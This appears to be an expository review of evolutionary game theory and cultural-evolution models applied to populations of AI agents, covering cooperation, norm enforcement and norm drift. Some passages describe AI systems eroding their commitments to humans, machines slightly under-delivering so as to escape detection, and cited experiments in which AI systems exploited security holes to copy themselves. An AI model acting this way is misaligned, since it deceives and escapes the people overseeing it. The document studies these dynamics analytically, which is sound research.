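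Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable because it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. The defector alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages the same 3 points per round that two cooperators each get. Because it starts with a 5, it gets about 31 points over an expected ten rounds, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get only 30 each. With the payoffs used here, defectors can therefore invade a population that plays win-stay, lose-shift.

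Win-stay, lose-shift does better in a donor game with a large enough benefit. Imhof and colleagues let it compete with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and defection in endless matches where players sometimes make mistakes. In a large population with very rare mutation, win-stay, lose-shift prevails if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and defection prevails if it is less. Tit-for-tat never prevails, but it gets the population out of defection. Without it, the benefit would have to be at least three times the cost for win-stay, lose-shift to prevail.

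These thresholds depend on which strategies the modeller includes. In a calculation for 10,000 agents with a benefit of twice the cost, the population spent 92% of its time at defection. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, the population spent 67% of its time at that strategy and 30% at defection. Nobody knows which strategies future AI agents will use, which limits what such models can predict about them.

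Mistakes can even make a strategy evolutionarily stable. If every sequence of moves sometimes occurs by accident, agents eventually reveal how they would react to each one, so strategies that react differently earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* showed that a pure strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Always defecting meets this condition too, so mistakes can also help keep a population defecting.

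### Why more mutation can help

Many of these models assume that mutation is so rare that one strategy usually takes over before the next one appears. This makes the calculations much easier but leaves out the protection that a steady trickle of defectors provides. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) drops this assumption and lets agents in a donor game choose new strategies at random more often.

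Cooperation was much more common, even when its benefit was only slightly larger than its cost. In one example, 100 agents could use any of three strategies (generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate or always defect), and the cost was 70% of the benefit. If fewer than about 0.4% of strategy updates were mutations, almost all agents defected almost all the time. At mutation rates between roughly 2.5% and 6%, agents cooperated about 90% of the time. Far above that range, random choice overwhelmed selection and cooperation fell.

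Mutation helped in two ways. In a defecting population, it kept supplying generous players until there were enough of them for cooperation to be advantageous. In a cooperative population, it kept a few defectors around, so unconditional cooperators scored slightly less than generous players. Similarly, in the table above, each percentage point of defectors lowers an unconditional cooperator's score by 0.09 points per match relative to tit-for-tat. This difference is small, but it means that selection steadily favours reciprocity instead of leaving the population to drift neutrally.

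*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this to larger populations and other games. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5%, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating, even though helpers lost almost as much as recipients gained. When the mutation rate was below 0.01%, it spent more time defecting. Population size mattered because a large population can hold many different reciprocal strategies at once, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. More mutation shortened the periods of cooperation in populations of 100, but left them about as long or lengthened them in populations of 500 or 1,000. The company's 200 assistants fall between 100 and 500.

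Nowak's result also depends on how new strategies are generated. In most of his simulations, two thirds of a mutant's reactions were almost certain to be either cooperation or defection, and the rest were drawn evenly from the whole range in between. When all reactions were drawn evenly, evolution reached the highest payoff in few games. Most of the simulations also used endless matches, which favour reciprocity.

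In both studies, agents mutate independently, but a new model release changes many assistants in the same way within weeks. If a random 30% of assistants switch each quarter and the new model always cooperates, 51% of the population cooperates unconditionally after two quarters. This share exceeds 4/9 without any drift or selection. A release could also bring in enough reciprocators to end a period of defection. High turnover is therefore equivalent to the helpful mutation in these studies only if the newcomers are varied.

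How users compare strategies also matters. *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* analyses a contest in which a random challenger replaces the resident strategy if it wins a comparison. In endless matches between strategies that react only to the previous round, every stable state has the highest possible payoff if the comparison treats both strategies alike and credits each with what it earns against itself. Comparing a whole team that uses the old strategy with a whole team that uses the new one meets both conditions, but testing how a lone newcomer scores among the old assistants does not.

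### When the payoffs evolve too

The payoffs have been fixed so far, but *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets them evolve along with the strategies. Its 100 agents play endless donor games and react only to the previous round. Cooperation starts with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Rare mutations change either an agent's strategy or its payoffs, and each unit added to the cost adds 1.25 to the benefit.

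In a cooperative population, selection favors mutations that raise both the cost and the benefit of cooperation, because they increase the net gain from mutual cooperation. If the cost grows from 1 to 10, for example, the benefit grows from 3 to 14.25 and the net gain from 2 to 4.25. But the ratio of benefit to cost, which determines which cooperative strategies can resist invasion, falls from 3 to about 1.4. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a ratio above 2, so it becomes vulnerable once the cost passes 7/3. As more cooperative strategies become vulnerable, defection takes over. In many of the simulations the average payoff also fell, even though the payoff from mutual cooperation had risen.

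Stewart and Plotkin also let exploited agents evolve ways to recover part of their loss. After cooperation collapsed, the game changed into one where an agent does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too, and agents began taking turns cooperating and defecting.

The collapse still occurred when selection was weak and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies, but it depends on how costs and benefits are linked. If the benefit can grow while the cost stays the same, cooperation remains stable. If costs rise faster than benefits and each mutation affects only the agent that carries it, cooperative strategies become more common, because the population evolves towards smaller favours with a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

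## Small populations with continuing mutation, and a simulated farm economy

A strategy that drives out one small group of mutants may still lose to a later one. Mutants keep arriving, several may arrive together, and in a small population even a losing strategy can become the majority by chance. The replicator equation leaves out chance because it describes a population so large that chance averages out. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that there is no population size above which it is generally enough to check whether rare mutants can invade.

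### Chance takeovers

The standard model of a finite population is the Moran process. At each step, a random agent leaves and a copy of another takes its place. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

Suppose that *k* of *N* agents play a mutant strategy, and let *r*ₖ be the residents' average payoff divided by the mutants' average payoff at that point. The strategy of a single mutant then takes over with probability

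φ = 1/(1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ + …),

where the last term is the product of all *N* − 1 ratios. If mutants always earn the same as residents, every ratio is 1 and φ is 1/*N*.

Suppose each of ten agents plays a match with every other agent, with the same payoffs and expected match length as before. A lone tit-for-tat player among nine defectors earns 9 points per match, while the defectors average 10.4. With two tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat earns more than defection. The formula gives a single tit-for-tat player a 17% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. A single defector among nine tit-for-tat players has only a 0.7% chance of taking over.

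If mutation is so rare that one strategy always takes over before the next mutant appears, these two numbers also determine how the population divides its time in the long run. Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors showed in 2006 that the time everyone spends playing a given strategy is proportional to the chance that a single mutant with that strategy takes over a population playing the other. Here the population would spend 17/(17 + 0.7), or about 96%, of its time at tit-for-tat.

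Economists had already studied stochastic stability with a different process. In 1993, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, modelled strategies that spread according to their current success while mutations continue in every period. Peyton Young analysed a related model in the same year. A population leaves an equilibrium when enough agents mutate at about the same time to give another strategy a higher payoff. The stochastically stable equilibrium is the one that takes more simultaneous mutations to leave. In a population of 200 agents, 13 mutants are enough to move it from defection to tit-for-tat, but 188 are needed to move it back, so tit-for-tat is stochastically stable.

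So tit-for-tat has a strong advantage when these are the only two strategies, but adding unconditional cooperators makes defection more common. A single unconditional cooperator among nine tit-for-tat players is a neutral mutant, so it has a 10% chance of taking over. If it does, a single defector then has a 49% chance of replacing the unconditional cooperators. If every mutation is equally likely, the population of ten spends about 59% of its time at tit-for-tat, 10% at unconditional cooperation and 31% at defection, compared with 4% at defection without the unconditional cooperators.

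A change that requires many simultaneous mutations can take extremely long to occur. Suppose that 1% of agents mutate per generation and that unsuccessful mutants switch back after one generation. Among 200 defectors, 13 or more would switch to tit-for-tat together about once in six million generations. Among 2,000 defectors, 119 would have to switch together, which would happen less than once in 10⁵⁰ generations. Neutral drift doesn't require simultaneous mutations. A larger population produces more neutral mutants, but each is proportionally less likely to take over, so the expected wait for a successful one stays about the same. Over the company's eight generations, how cooperation is lost therefore matters more than the long-run average.

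### Farms that share with humans

In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a norm without this advantage. Its agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. In each round, barley farms meet hops farms at random, and both must agree to trade before either can brew beer. Each farm then sends a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and copies of the surviving strategies replace them in proportion to what each farm invested.

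With *s* = 0.5, a farm that shares invests half as much as a selfish farm that trades equally often, and a whole population that shares also invests half as much as a selfish one. Robert Boyd and colleagues had explained costly punishment among humans by the success of groups that practise it, but Chassang points out that this explanation fails here because beer sent to humans doesn't benefit the farms.

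The only way farms can discipline each other is to refuse trade. Chassang assumes that they can see each other's constitutions, meaning short lists of principles that guide an agent's decisions. He compares four constitutions:

- An altruist returns at least 50% of its beer to humans and trades with anyone.
- An altruistic enforcer also returns at least 50%, but refuses partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
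- A norm enforcer adds a recursive rule to this. It also refuses partners that don't restrict whom they trade with, or don't demand the same selectiveness from their own partners.
- A pragmatic norm enforcer shares less and enforces less when the rest of the population has stopped sharing.

All four also tell farms to avoid rotten seeds, which yield nothing.

Proposition 1 concerns populations without the recursive rule. Suppose some farms share, some also refuse partners that don't share, and some also refuse partners that trade with non-sharers. No farm checks whether its partner follows the last of these rules, so a farm that drops it loses no trade and may gain some. Farms without the rule therefore grow at least as fast as farms that keep it. Once the rule has disappeared, farms can also start trading with non-sharers without losing partners, and eventually they can stop sharing without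 losing partners. This is the problem of second-order free riders, and adding any finite number of further checks only moves it up a level. Chassang proves that no such population is both evolutionarily stable and beneficial to humans. A purely selfish population is stable, because a lone farm that shares grows more slowly and a lone enforcer finds nobody it is willing to trade with.

Proposition 2 shows that the recursive rule solves the problem of rare mutants. Norm enforcers refuse to trade with any farm that has weakened any part of the constitution, so mutants can trade only with each other. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, they invest at most ε on average, while norm enforcers invest (1 − *s*)(1 − ε). The norm enforcers grow faster and drive the mutants out as long as ε is below (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), which is one third when *s* = 0.5.

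The same calculation shows how lopsided the contest is. Selfish farms have to reach only one third of the population before they grow faster, while norm enforcers have to reach two thirds. Proposition 3 works out the consequence for a Moran process with norm enforcers and selfish farms. When there are *k* selfish farms, the ratio *r*ₖ equals (1 − *s*)(*N* − *k*)/*k*. Putting these ratios into the formula for φ gives

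- a chance of 1/(2 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) that a single selfish farm takes over the norm enforcers, and
- a chance of ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1) that a single norm enforcer takes over the selfish farms.

For ten farms and *s* = 0.5, about one selfish mutant in 38 takes over a population of norm enforcers, but only one norm enforcer in 19,683 takes over a selfish population. Both are less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, so each population resists the other, but a selfish population is 512 times less likely to be displaced by a mutant. If mutations in both directions are equally common and very rare, norm enforcers make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time (1/513).

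In a larger population, norm enforcers have an even smaller long-run share, but selfish farms are also much less likely to displace them in any given generation. Among a hundred farms, only about one selfish mutant in 2.7 × 10¹⁷ would take over. So if mutations are rare, a hundred norm enforcers would in practice never be displaced, even though their long-run share is close to zero.

Chassang's remedy is to make the norm conditional on how common its enforcers are. In theory, a pragmatic norm enforcer changes its behavior as its own type's share of the population passes three thresholds. Below the first, which must be at least one half, it acts like a selfish farm, trading with everyone and sending nothing to humans. Above the first, it trades only with its own type. It starts sharing above the second and shares the full amount *s* above the third.

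With *s* = 0.5, Proposition 4 requires sharing to start no lower than two thirds of the population. Pragmatic farms then never grow more slowly than selfish ones, whatever their share of the population, so the population spends at least half of its time in the all-pragmatic state when mutation is rare and equally common in both directions. The figure can be much higher, and the formula gives about 98% for ten farms with thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%.

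Pragmatic farms achieve this stability by giving humans nothing while the farms are a minority. This creates a weakness that a model with two types can't show. A minority farm never uses the rule to return to sharing, so a farm that has lost the rule does just as well. The rule can therefore be lost through drift before it is needed, just as tit-for-tat can drift into unconditional cooperation. Chassang added unconditional altruists as a third type in a numerical check with 30 farms, and pragmatic enforcement still did much better than the other two forms. But he did not include a type that behaves pragmatically in a minority and stays selfish in a majority.

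### The same farms run by a language model

To study constitutions written as text, Chassang let OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. He ran the simulation ten times for each constitution, and every farm in a run started with the same one. In each round, a farm chose between two seeds, decided whether to trade and chose how much of its beer to return to humans, in steps of 10%. Forty farms then died, and new ones inherited the constitutions of farms that had invested in expansion.

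The constitutions changed in two ways. In each round, each farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten slots for principles rewritten from scratch by the model, using only the events of the latest round. The model then revised the whole text, following a prompt to preserve existing principles and add new observations, such as which seeds had yielded most. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so principles about humans shared limited space with advice about seeds.

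| Initial constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| **Altruistic enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Norm enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic norm enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The share of beer sent to humans, which Chassang calls the alignment share, fell over time under all four constitutions. Under the first three, it averaged about 6% in the last twenty rounds.

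The recursive rule made little difference to the total amount of beer humans received (p = 0.86). Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did (p = 0.059), but they refused so many trades that they brewed 17% less beer. Pragmatic enforcers completed about as many trades as norm enforcers and sent humans about a quarter more beer (p ≈ 0.05).

Pragmatic enforcers also did best with other models. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as in the table. With OpenAI's older gpt-5-mini, Chassang made one run per constitution under each of two methods of rewriting. Pragmatic enforcers came first both times, at about 40%, but whether norm enforcers or altruistic enforcers did better depended on the method.

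The reason pragmatic enforcers did better is less clear. Under their written constitution, unlike the one in Proposition 4, they should return 50% when their partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise, never zero. If farms returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the last round, pragmatic enforcers keep all their trading restrictions. Below that, they require only that a partner return something. They receive the average each round so that they can apply this rule, but the other farms do not. Some of their advantage might come from this regular reminder of what humans receive. Giving all four types the average would test this.

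The constitutions rarely became purely selfish. Many late ones still mentioned humans or required some sharing, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Farms also kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing, even though selective trading no longer served its original purpose.

### Why the norm collapsed so quickly

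Chassang uses Proposition 3 to explain why norm enforcement collapsed. But that result assumes very rare mutation, and with a hundred farms it implies an extremely long wait before collapse, whereas the simulated farms lost most of their alignment within a hundred rounds. Frequent rewriting of the farms' principles is a more likely cause than a single selfish farm taking over by chance.

A rough calculation shows how large that stream can be before selection fails to contain it. It assumes a very large population with *s* = 0.5, in which 40% of farms die each round and selfish farms never turn back into norm enforcers. Under Chassang's growth rule, the norm enforcers can hold out if fewer than about 4.3% of them turn selfish per round, and selfish farms then stay below a fifth of the population. Above that rate, selfish farms pass one third and take over, however large the population is.

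In the simulation, three of a norm enforcer's four principles concern sharing or trade. Each round, there is a 25% chance that one of its ten slots is rewritten, so it has a 7.5% chance per round of losing one of those three principles. Such a loss doesn't always make a farm selfish, but the general revision after each round can weaken the principles further.

Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to save money by speeding up evolution, but the two rates have opposite effects. Faster replacement gives selection more chances to remove selfish farms, while faster rewriting creates more of them. If only 10% of farms died per round, the limit in the calculation above would fall from 4.3% to about 1.1%. If an employee edits an assistant's prompt every week but changes models once a year, cooperation is therefore less likely to last than the simulation's 40% turnover would suggest. *Critical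 Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found a similar tipping point in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where populations evolved towards cooperation or defection depending on, among other things, their rates of mutation and replacement.

The wording of the constitutions also left a gap, because norm enforcers return 50% but accept partners that commit to 40%. A farm that lowers its commitment to 40% can keep 60% of its beer instead of 50%, so it invests 20% more without losing any trades. Selection should push sharing down to the lowest level that partners accept, even if all farms enforce the rule perfectly.

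### What partners can see

All of Chassang's results rely on farms knowing what kind of partner they face. In the simulation, a farm sees its partner's constitution or an accurate summary of it, and no farm can present a false one. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a good deal about the constitution of its Claude models, but that outsiders would find it hard to verify that a model applies it to every important decision. Farms could instead judge each other by past behaviour, but this would bring back the problems of records, including errors.

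*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how much damage small errors can do. In its model, firms buy machines that use electricity to make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. Each machine's software determines how many copies it makes before making consumer goods. In equilibrium, every machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself. A mutant that makes more than one will spread if it gets as much electricity as the others. Humans have considerable power in this economy, because firms decide how much electricity to give each machine and buyers decide what to pay for it.

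If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can keep such mutants from spreading. Their copies sell for a low price, so firms give the mutants less electricity and they reproduce more slowly. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the mutants spread. Ely and Szentes mainly study the case in between, in which buyers see the number of copies a machine has made, plus some random error. Their Theorem 3 states that with any such error, however small, the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

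The proof considers mutants that differ only slightly from the rest. Suppose errors have a triangular distribution, becoming steadily rarer up to a maximum of 0.1. Buyers then know something is wrong only if they observe more than 1.1 copies, which happens 0.5% of the time with a machine that makes 1.01. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies each time, the machine would still leave 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies on average, so it would slowly spread. Making the difference ten times smaller makes the reproductive advantage ten times smaller but the risk of detection a hundred times smaller, so some mutant always differs little enough to spread.

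This result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they were spread evenly up to a maximum of 0.1, buyers would catch the same mutant 5% of the time, and it would leave only about 0.96 copies if buyers destroyed its copies whenever they caught it. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the probability density is continuous. The theorem also doesn't give the speed of the decline, and an advantage of 0.5% takes about 140 generations to double the mutants' numbers relative to the rest. Still, the theorem suggests that Chassang's norm enforcers would have trouble with farms that return slightly less than they promise.

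### Lost principles and merged farms

Propositions 3 and 4 also assume that selfish farms turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to rediscover it. In the example with ten farms, pragmatic enforcers hold the population 98% of the time. That share falls to about 32% if the mutation that restores their constitution is a hundred times rarer than the one that destroys it, and to about 4.5% if it is a thousand times rarer, so the guarantee of at least half fails in both cases.

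García and Traulsen (2012) had found a similar bias. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, they re-examined standard results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and for costly punishment in public goods games. Those results assumed that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. They found less cooperation under plausible alternatives to that assumption.

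New farms inherit a text that their predecessors have edited, so every loss passes to later farms. People could instead give each new farm the original constitution from a master copy, and replacement would then restore the norm as well as threaten it. Chassang deliberately leaves this out because he wants to know whether agents can keep each other aligned after humans have lost control. A company that still controls its assistants' prompts has an easier problem, because it can use a master copy.

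Refusing trade also works only while farms need each other. If one owner grew both barley and hops, it could brew beer and ignore every refusal. Chassang accepts that his approach can't succeed if production becomes highly concentrated. He argues, correctly, that a few language-model providers could still serve many separate agents with different principles, but those agents might not mutate independently. If 40% of them run on one model and its next release makes them ignore the norm, the population passes the one-third barrier in a single step.

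### Who does the selecting

The farm economy formalises a broader worry. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will make safety measures matter less in determining which AI systems survive, and that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. The most influential systems would then be those that spread themselves with little regard for humans. For example, he compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only tries not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so companies that want to keep up will adopt it. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. He also expects evolution to be fast, because AI systems could produce many generations within minutes.

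Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success) do not determine which traits will spread. Dogs meet all three conditions, but breeders have made many of them docile by deciding which ones reproduce. So far, AI systems are also domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich stress that this doesn't make them safe, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and a military could breed lethal systems just as some people breed fighting dogs.

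They add that AI developers copy ideas from each other and redesign systems in large steps, so AI evolution has little of the gradual, parent-to-child descent typical of biology. Market competition doesn't have to reward danger either. Aviation, as Hendrycks also acknowledges, became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it and accidents could ruin a company. But passengers bear the risk of a crash, whereas users benefit when their assistant takes too much of a shared allowance. Customer choice protects outsiders only if something else, such as regulation or liability, makes customers or providers pay for the harm.

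A newer exchange concerns how well people can judge the AI systems they breed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts current methods that evolve prompts and models as breeding, because humans choose the benchmarks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, since people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited security holes to copy themselves.

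Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders always worked this way before modern genetics. He sees no feedback loop in today's systems through which a deceptive model would leave more copies of itself. Ely and Szentes's model shows that his answer depends on the selector controlling how many copies are made. The firms in the model are also intelligent selectors with imperfect information, but they fail because each machine determines how many copies of itself it makes. A dog breeder who overlooks a slightly disobedient dog can still limit the number of its puppies. Ely and Szentes regard the use of AI to train AI as an early case of machines making machines, so developers may lose some of this control as they hand over more of the training.

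The company's assistants are still much closer to the dogs. They don't write or buy their successors, and spending more of the shared allowance doesn't directly produce copies of them. It can make them look better to the employees who choose among models, but this form of selection is slower and easier to correct. Chassang's simulated farms fit the ecosystem scenario entirely. He acknowledges that official reports on a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves, though he argues that their ideas spread.

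Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks but share his fear of AI systems that reproduce and compete without human supervision, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would need a way to recognise the gradual cases. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it has measurable thresholds. One possible measure is the share of new agents that start from instructions their predecessors edited, instead of from a master copy that people maintain.

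## How norms change as they are copied

Selection is not the only threat to a cooperative norm. The norm can also disappear although no agent gains by dropping it, because successors copy it imperfectly. Suppose that every agent has one successor per generation. Of the agents that follow a norm, 5% fail to pass it on. Of the successors to other agents, 1% pick it up anyway, perhaps because an employee has the same idea again. If *x* is the share of agents that follow the norm, the next generation's share is

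*x*′ = 0.95*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.94*x*.

The share stops changing at 0.01/0.06 = 1/6. It moves 6% of the remaining distance toward that value in each generation, so if everyone follows the norm at first, the share after *n* generations is 1/6 + (5/6) × 0.94ⁿ. That is 67% after the eight generations in which the company's assistants turn over, and 59% after eleven.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) uses the same equation for two competing languages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) fits an equation of this form to the wording of agents on a public wiki. The share of assistants following the norm settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and how fast it gets there depends only on their sum. If both rates were ten times lower, the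 share would still settle at 1/6, but after eight generations 96% of the assistants would follow the norm.

A master copy also changes the long-run share of agents that hold the norm. If one in ten successors starts from a master copy that contains the norm and the rest copy their predecessors as before, that share settles at 71%.

### Random copying

A norm can disappear even when agents copy perfectly, because chance decides which agents the newcomers copy. In the neutral model of cultural change, *N* newcomers replace all *N* agents each generation. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen predecessor or, with a small probability μ, invents a new variant. No variant is more attractive than another.

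Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) found in *Random drift and culture change* that this model reproduces the distribution of popularity among American first names and among the decorations on pottery from early farming villages near Bonn. In both cases a few variants are very common and most are rare. Acerbi explains in *transmission biases* that the model also makes precise predictions about turnover in popularity rankings.

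A good fit doesn't prove that people copy at random, since some forms of selection produce similar distributions. Kandler and Shennan (2013), in *A non-equilibrium neutral model for analysing cultural change*, therefore studied changes over time in pottery of the same culture from southwest Germany. More of the motifs present at the start of each phase were still in use at its end than if potters had copied at random, so some kind of selection must have preserved the rare motifs.

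Chance removes a norm faster in a small population than in a large one. If a tenth of the agents follow the norm, the probability that no newcomer copies it is 0.9 to the power *N*, which is 12% in a team of twenty but less than one in a billion among two hundred. Without innovation, one of two equally common variants replaces the other after about 28 generations on average in the team of twenty, and after about 280 among two hundred. Eight generations are too few for chance alone to have much effect on how common a norm is when half the company follows it. The 5% loss in the first model, by contrast, lowers the average share at the same rate whatever the population size.

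### Choosing whom to copy

Newcomers rarely choose at random. Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out the main alternatives in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

Payoff-biased copying, one of the ways selection works, favours agents that earn more. If newcomers in the loss-and-recovery model copy followers of the norm 10% more often than others, relative to each group's size, the followers' resting share rises from 17% to 54%. If following the norm lowers an agent's payoff and newcomers copy followers 10% less often, the resting share falls from 17% to 7%.

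Prestige-biased copying favours agents or people with high standing, even if their standing has nothing to do with the behaviour being copied. For example, employees might copy the prompts of a colleague known for good presentations. This helps a norm if admired people happen to follow it, but it also increases the effect of chance. If all newcomers copied one of five admired prompts, a norm that half the company follows would have a 1/32 chance of being missing from all five.

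Conformist copying favours whatever is common, and more than in proportion. Suppose that each newcomer looks at three random agents and does what most of them do. It then follows the norm with probability

*x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*) = *x* + *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1).

The last term is positive when *x* is above one half and negative when *x* is below it. A norm's share rises from 70% to 78% in one generation, while a share of 30% falls to 22%.

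With conformity and the same copying errors as before (5% loss and 1% recovery), a norm that everyone follows at first settles at 94% adherence instead of 17%. But a norm that starts below 55% falls to about 1%. If the company gave 40% of its assistants a better rule for sharing the allowance, conformity would nearly eliminate it.

Conformity protects a norm in this way only if it is fairly strong. If a share *D* of newcomers copy the majority of three agents and the rest copy one random agent, the last term in the formula is multiplied by *D*. A large share of agents then keep following the norm only if *D* is at least about 0.4. At *D* = 1/3, the share eventually falls to 3%, which is lower than without any conformity. The fall is slow, however, and 82% of agents still follow the norm after eight generations.

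Swamp sparrows seem to copy songs accurately and to conform. *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song* (Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki) fitted models to the songs of 615 birds and estimated that young birds learn 1.85% of syllables wrongly and favour common syllables.

### Norms that vary by degree

All of this assumes that an agent either follows a norm or doesn't, but many norms are a matter of degree, such as how long to hold a job back or how much beer to send to humans. *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms* (Yan, Mathew and Boyd, 2023) argues that conformity does not keep norms of this kind stable.

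Suppose the assistants hold non-urgent jobs for eight hours, but would hold them for two on their own. Each generation copies the average of the last one but ends up 10% closer to two hours. After eight generations, they hold jobs for about four and a half hours. Conforming to the average can't restore the eight-hour norm, because the average itself has moved and no remaining agent follows it.

Rewards can stop norms from drifting all the way to what agents are inclined to do. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, find that payoff-biased copying settles somewhere between the value that pays best and the value that agents are inclined towards. They also find that when several groups reward members for behaving like their own group and unlike the others, the groups stay different indefinitely, unless their shared inclination is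 too strong. That result applies to markers of membership, such as dress or accent. For behaviour that neither marks membership nor has any practical use, Manning and his coauthors expect all groups to end up doing what their members are inclined to do.

### What successors already expect

A successor without a written rule must infer one from what its predecessor did. Researchers call a chain of such inferences iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish analysed it for learners that use Bayes' rule to combine evidence with a prior, which is the probability a learner gives each possibility before seeing evidence.

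For example, a new assistant might read its predecessor's log to find out whether it used to hold non-urgent jobs until the evening. An assistant with this habit holds 90% of such jobs, and an assistant without it holds 10%. The newcomer's prior for the habit is 20%. If it reads one entry and the job was held, the probability rises to

(0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

If the job was not held, the probability drops to 3%. Suppose that the newcomer samples, which means that it adopts the habit with exactly the probability it has calculated. Its own log then becomes the evidence for the next newcomer. This is the loss-and-recovery model again, except that the two rates now follow from the prior and the evidence:

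| Log entries read | Loss per generation | Recovery per generation | Resting share | Share after eight generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 37% | 9.4% | 20% | 21% |
| **3** | 11% | 2.7% | 20% | 46% |
| **10** | 0.19% | 0.05% | 20% | 98% |

The resting share equals the prior in every row. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of possible rules and any amount of evidence, as long as the chain can get from each rule to every other. The prior has an effect at every handover, while the first assistant's behaviour enters the chain only once. More evidence slows the process but doesn't change the resting share. Over eight generations, however, whether each assistant sees one log entry or ten matters much more than the resting share.

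People behave in a similar way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant learned the relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the chains settled on a positive linear relation, whatever the first participant had seen. The paper also cites evidence of similar dynamics in learners that don't use Bayes' rule.

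### When chains do not end at the prior

The result depends on the learner sampling its rule. A learner that always picks the most probable rule adopts the habit in the example whenever the single entry shows a held job. The chances of loss and recovery are then both 10%, and the resting share is 50%. Any prior between 10% and 50% gives the same result. If the prior is below 10%, no single entry is enough for the newcomer to adopt the habit, so it disappears at the first handover and never returns. Language models may sample or pick the most probable rule, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell which a given model does.

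Learners can also misjudge their evidence. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) simulates jurors who all saw the same trial but treat the previous juror's vote as new information. Each juror begins with a 60% probability that the plaintiff is right, yet in the long run 67% of them vote for the plaintiff. Information from outside the chain, such as complaints from users, also changes the result. If successors copy a written rule word for word and always obey it, the norm stays as it started.

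The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior, which is most plausible for successors built on the same base model. Their norms should drift towards what that model does by default. A company could estimate that default in advance by starting many copies with empty logs and recording how they behave. Copying errors will tend to restore the evening habit after a bad period if the model holds back 80% of non-urgent jobs without being told to, but will gradually weaken it if the model holds back only 5%.

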